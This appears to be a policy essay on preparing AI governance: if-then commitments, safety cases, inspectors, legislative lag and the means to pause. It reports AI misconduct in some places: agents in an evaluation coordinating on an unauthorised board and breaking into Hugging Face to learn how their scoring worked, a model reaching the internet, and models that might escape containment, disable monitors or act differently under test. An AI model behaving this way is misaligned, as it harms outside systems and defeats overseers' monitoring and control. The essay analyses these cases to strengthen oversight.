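If people concentrate on making superintelligence safe and leave it to solve the other problems, it may arrive too late for some of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, such as searching for new drugs by hand. But a small group might use a less advanced AI to seize control of a country before anyone had a superintelligence to help prevent it. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent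 of future power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but a country that had already won would have no reason to share.

Most of the suggested preparations would waste little if the explosion never came. Governments could let civil servants use the best AI models and could agree in advance on a trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without one, each advance might look too small to justify a response.

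MacAskill and Moorhouse count slowing AI down as a form of preparation. They also suggest the opposite approach of starting the explosion earlier, so that it lasts longer and its fastest period is less extreme. If researchers find the easier improvements now, fewer will remain for AI to find all at once. This is the overhang argument again, and its drawback is that starting earlier leaves people less time to prepare.

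### Protective technology and resilience

Another way to prepare is to develop protective technologies first. Drago supports this approach, called differential technology development. An example in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) is a California bill that would require companies making DNA to order to follow federal screening standards. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, endorsed the bill. Screening could catch an order for a dangerous virus whether the customer had used a frontier model, an old one or none.

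MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* questions whether defence can keep up, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to use in an attack than to defend against. This objection is stronger for disease than for software. A software company can send a security update to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades, which would leave more time for adaptation. After researchers invent a method, companies must still turn it into products, and customers must change how they work. Factory owners needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them.

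Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to restricting AI to a few organizations. Resilience is the ability to withstand accidents and misuse and recover from them. Email filters, for instance, can block a fraudulent message no matter which model wrote it. Their argument is a good reason to think rules on the use of AI in hospitals or courts can arrive in time. It is less reassuring about accidents inside AI companies, where a dangerous model can cause harm before any customer adopts it.

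### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain protections in place if a stated warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users could not easily get such help. To write a commitment, a company names a dangerous capability, chooses a test for it, describes the protection it will need, and says what it will do if that protection is not ready.

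MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such a commitment requires only designing and running the tests until the warning sign appears. People who disagree about the danger can therefore accept the same commitment, because a sceptic expects never to have to act on it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve company policies that are broadly similar, and traces them to an idea METR introduced in 2023.

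A commitment works without a pause only if the warning comes early enough. Suppose a measured capability doubles every d months, a test raises the alarm at level A, and the model becomes dangerous at level D. The developer then has

d · log2(D/A)

months of notice. If the protection takes L months to build, development has to stop for

L − d · log2(D/A)

months, or not at all if this number is negative. For example, suppose that the alarm sounds at a quarter of the dangerous level and that the protection takes 12 months. If capability doubles every seven months, the developer has 14 months of notice and need not stop. If it doubles every four months, the developer has only eight and must stop for the other four. A protection that takes two years to build would need an alarm at 1/64 of the dangerous level.

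### Safety cases before training

*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Companies now also use it for cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that capability tests are enough to argue that a weak AI model is safe if they show it is unable to cause a severe harm. Once a model might be able to cause such harm, the developer has to show that its safeguards work. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues presents safety cases as a way for companies to put their general safety policies into practice.

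OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training AI models. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave well, and how it will contain and monitor it. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff do not answer a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

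OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and was releasing models more slowly as a result. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought the plan would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but did not know whether it would be enough.

A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe. A dissenting report is a sensible precaution against this, but its author would still work for OpenAI.

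Safeguards may also be less independent than the evidence suggests. Suppose that containment, monitoring and the model's own training each fail in 10 per cent of dangerous situations. If these failures are independent, all three safeguards fail together in 0.1 per cent of situations. If they are otherwise independent but one situation in a hundred defeats all three at once, the total rises to about 1.1 per cent, eleven times as high. A model that is good at hacking might cause this kind of shared failure by escaping its restricted system and disabling the monitor.

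### Evaluators, auditors and incident reports

Outsiders could check a company's claims more independently. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column in the Irish Times, quotes Amodei's description of embedded evaluators, who would work inside AI companies. They would check that staff followed safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished products. The column notes a suspicion that the leading companies want a cosy cartel with regulators they control. Evaluators would be more convincing if the companies could not choose or dismiss them.

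The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants, and *The Closing Window* suggests a similar arrangement for AI. In September Lehane endorsed two California bills that would help create a profession of AI inspectors. One would set up a process for approving organisations that assess AI risks, and the other would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

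Lehane also wanted companies to give prompt written notice to anyone whose protected systems their models had broken into during development or testing. Such reports could warn other developers about a fault before they repeated it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested many of these safeguards. OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents in an evaluation of hacking skills and believed it had isolated them from one another. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. The breach reached Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the systems that run its live service, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training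 After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later said it had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL training, which it considered most dangerous. It had not monitored every other run in which a model could use tools.

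OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), also published on 20 July, describes a different incident. A model designed for long tasks had misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that it was valuable to release models gradually and learn from their failures.

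Both incidents support part of the case for parallel preparation. By mid-August, OpenAI required monitoring of all RL training and tool-using evaluations for models above a certain capability. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. These changes show that OpenAI's safeguards can improve while its models do.

But OpenAI made the main improvements after the attack, and it had to stop some of its work to make them. Even then, another agent reached the internet in September. Learning from failures is reasonable when the harm is limited, as it was at Hugging Face, but it would be a poor way to find out that a model could help someone start a pandemic.

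### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

OpenAI changed its procedures within weeks, while legislatures usually take years to change a law. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Legal scholars call this gap the pacing problem.

Acting earlier is only a partial solution. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, it is so widespread that changing it is expensive and slow. The Irish Times column predicts that AI rules will come late, perhaps after a survivable disaster, much as Britain tightened its regulation of medicines after thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

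The European Union's AI Act shows how early rules can miss later developments and how long it can take to fill the gap. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and included no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties during negotiations and reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but developers didn't have to comply with the new duties until August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026.

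EU duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed some of these duties to December 2027 and others to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

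American states have moved faster with narrower laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators introduced the California bill in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The New York bill followed in March 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI has supported both, along with Illinois's SB 315. Lehane hopes states will agree on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt nationwide, which he calls "reverse federalism".

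The table shows how much an exponentially growing quantity would increase while each law was on its way.

| Law and period | Months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, introduction to effect | 12 | 8x | 3.3x |
| New York's RAISE Act, introduction to effect | 22 | 45x | 8.8x |
| A two-year legislative process | 24 | 64x | 11x |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 63 | 55,000x | 512x |
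| EU AI Act, proposal to first high-risk duties | 79 | 880,000x | 2,500x |

A two-year process spans six doublings, or 64x growth, if each doubling takes four months, and about 3.4 doublings, or roughly 11x, if each takes seven. The four-month figures for the EU are too high, because AI improved more slowly in the early years of that process. Even so, the general-purpose models the Commission can now regulate are very different from those that existed when it proposed the Act.

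### Why a longer task horizon is not a proportional rise in danger

If the task horizon grows 64-fold while legislators debate a bill, AI does not necessarily become 64 times as dangerous. METR measures the horizon mostly on well-defined software tasks that a computer can score. It does not measure what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to stop, what systems the model can reach, or how well other people have defended their own systems.

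The danger from an AI agent can rise much faster or more slowly than its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the agent is equally likely to make a mistake that ruins the attempt in each hour's worth of work. If its horizon is h hours, its chance of success is 2^(−40/h).

| Horizon | Chance that one agent completes the attack |
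|---|---|
| 1 hour | About one in a trillion |
| 4 hours | 0.1% |
| 16 hours | 18% |
| 64 hours | 65% |
| 256 hours | 90% |

The chance of success rises about 180-fold when the horizon rises from 4 hours to 16, but only 1.4-fold when it rises from 64 to 256. A single agent with a 4-hour horizon would almost certainly fail, but if 700 tried independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one would succeed.

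A legislator can't use the growth rate alone to decide how urgent a law is. The most important period is when models go from almost never completing a dangerous task to often completing it, and that period may end before a two-year legislative process does.

### Rules that can keep up

One way to make a law last is to base it on what models can do. OpenAI wants Congress to pass national rules of this kind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman also proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether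 people could still monitor the model. The companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved.

Capability triggers require reliable measurements. OpenAI suggests using perplexity with other tests, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI asks staff to look for this in its guidelines for safety cases.

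A compute threshold is easier to measure but goes out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model from that time with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses the EU threshold to decide which research papers need extra evidence, but adds a second test to catch small models with dangerous capabilities.

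Legislators can also let officials update a law's details without new legislation. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to change the compute threshold and to designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities. American agencies have less freedom because, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress would therefore need to say plainly what an agency may change.

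Review dates give legislators a regular opportunity to correct mistakes. California's law requires a state department to recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model. This fits Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to reverse. But the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties is a warning that legislators can also use flexibility to weaken rules.

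A general duty, such as reporting break-ins, needs less updating, but its wording still matters. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not qualify under that heading. Even under a well-written duty, OpenAI would not have reported the break-in before 20 July, because it did not yet know that its agents were probably responsible. Reporting rules therefore work much better if developers also have to monitor their models.

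### When the safeguard is not ready

The most serious objection to preparing safeguards and rules during development is that a dangerous capability may appear before its safeguard, and the developer then has to stop. If nobody can pause AI, the promise to stop in an if-then commitment is worthless, and so is the veto in a safety case. People who believe AI development is inevitable therefore cannot consistently rely on commitments to stop.

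Supporters of building safeguards during development can reply that many commitments require less than stopping development. A company might have to strengthen its security, restrict who uses a model, or keep the model in-house. DNA screening, software updates and incident reports do not require anyone to stop development either. Building these safeguards would therefore still be worthwhile if a pause were impossible, but they would offer little protection against a model that was dangerous during training.

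A stronger reply is that developers can stop for at least a while, as events in 2026 showed. In September, Lehane promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system it could not make safe enough. According to InfoCom, Anthropic has delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks and says the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

Such stops are hardest to maintain when rivals continue, which is why Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge. OpenAI says that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it does not know whether other developers follow comparable standards. Shared rules would reduce this problem. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, but a voluntary body could not bind a company that refused to join. Altman and Brockman's November proposal also does not specify who would enforce its limits.

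Preparation during development should therefore include preparing to pause. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the laws, institutions and technology needed for a pause an "Off Switch". It argues that people should agree that humanity ought to be able to stop AI, even if they disagree about whether to do so. *The Closing Window* recommends steps that governments could take now without halting development.

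| What governments could do now | How it would help a later pause |
|---|---|
| Require new AI chips to report their location in order to work | Officials could find the chips |
| Encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips | Most chips would stay in a few large data centres |
| Limit exports of chipmaking equipment | Few factories would need monitoring |
| Fund chip monitoring that can withstand attacks by a state | Officials could stop training but allow inference |
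| Require reports on capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and protect whistleblowers | Officials would know when to act |
| Exchange data centre locations and updates on AI capabilities with rival states | Each side could better judge the danger and prepare for verification |

Peter Barnett believes these steps would cost relatively little. Several would be useful even if no pause followed. For example, officials who received incident reports could warn other companies. But encouraging customers to rent chips would give a few cloud companies more power over who can use AI, and some governments would object to chips that stop working unless they report their location.

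Governments would also have to act soon, because chips sold before a location rule took effect would not be covered by it.
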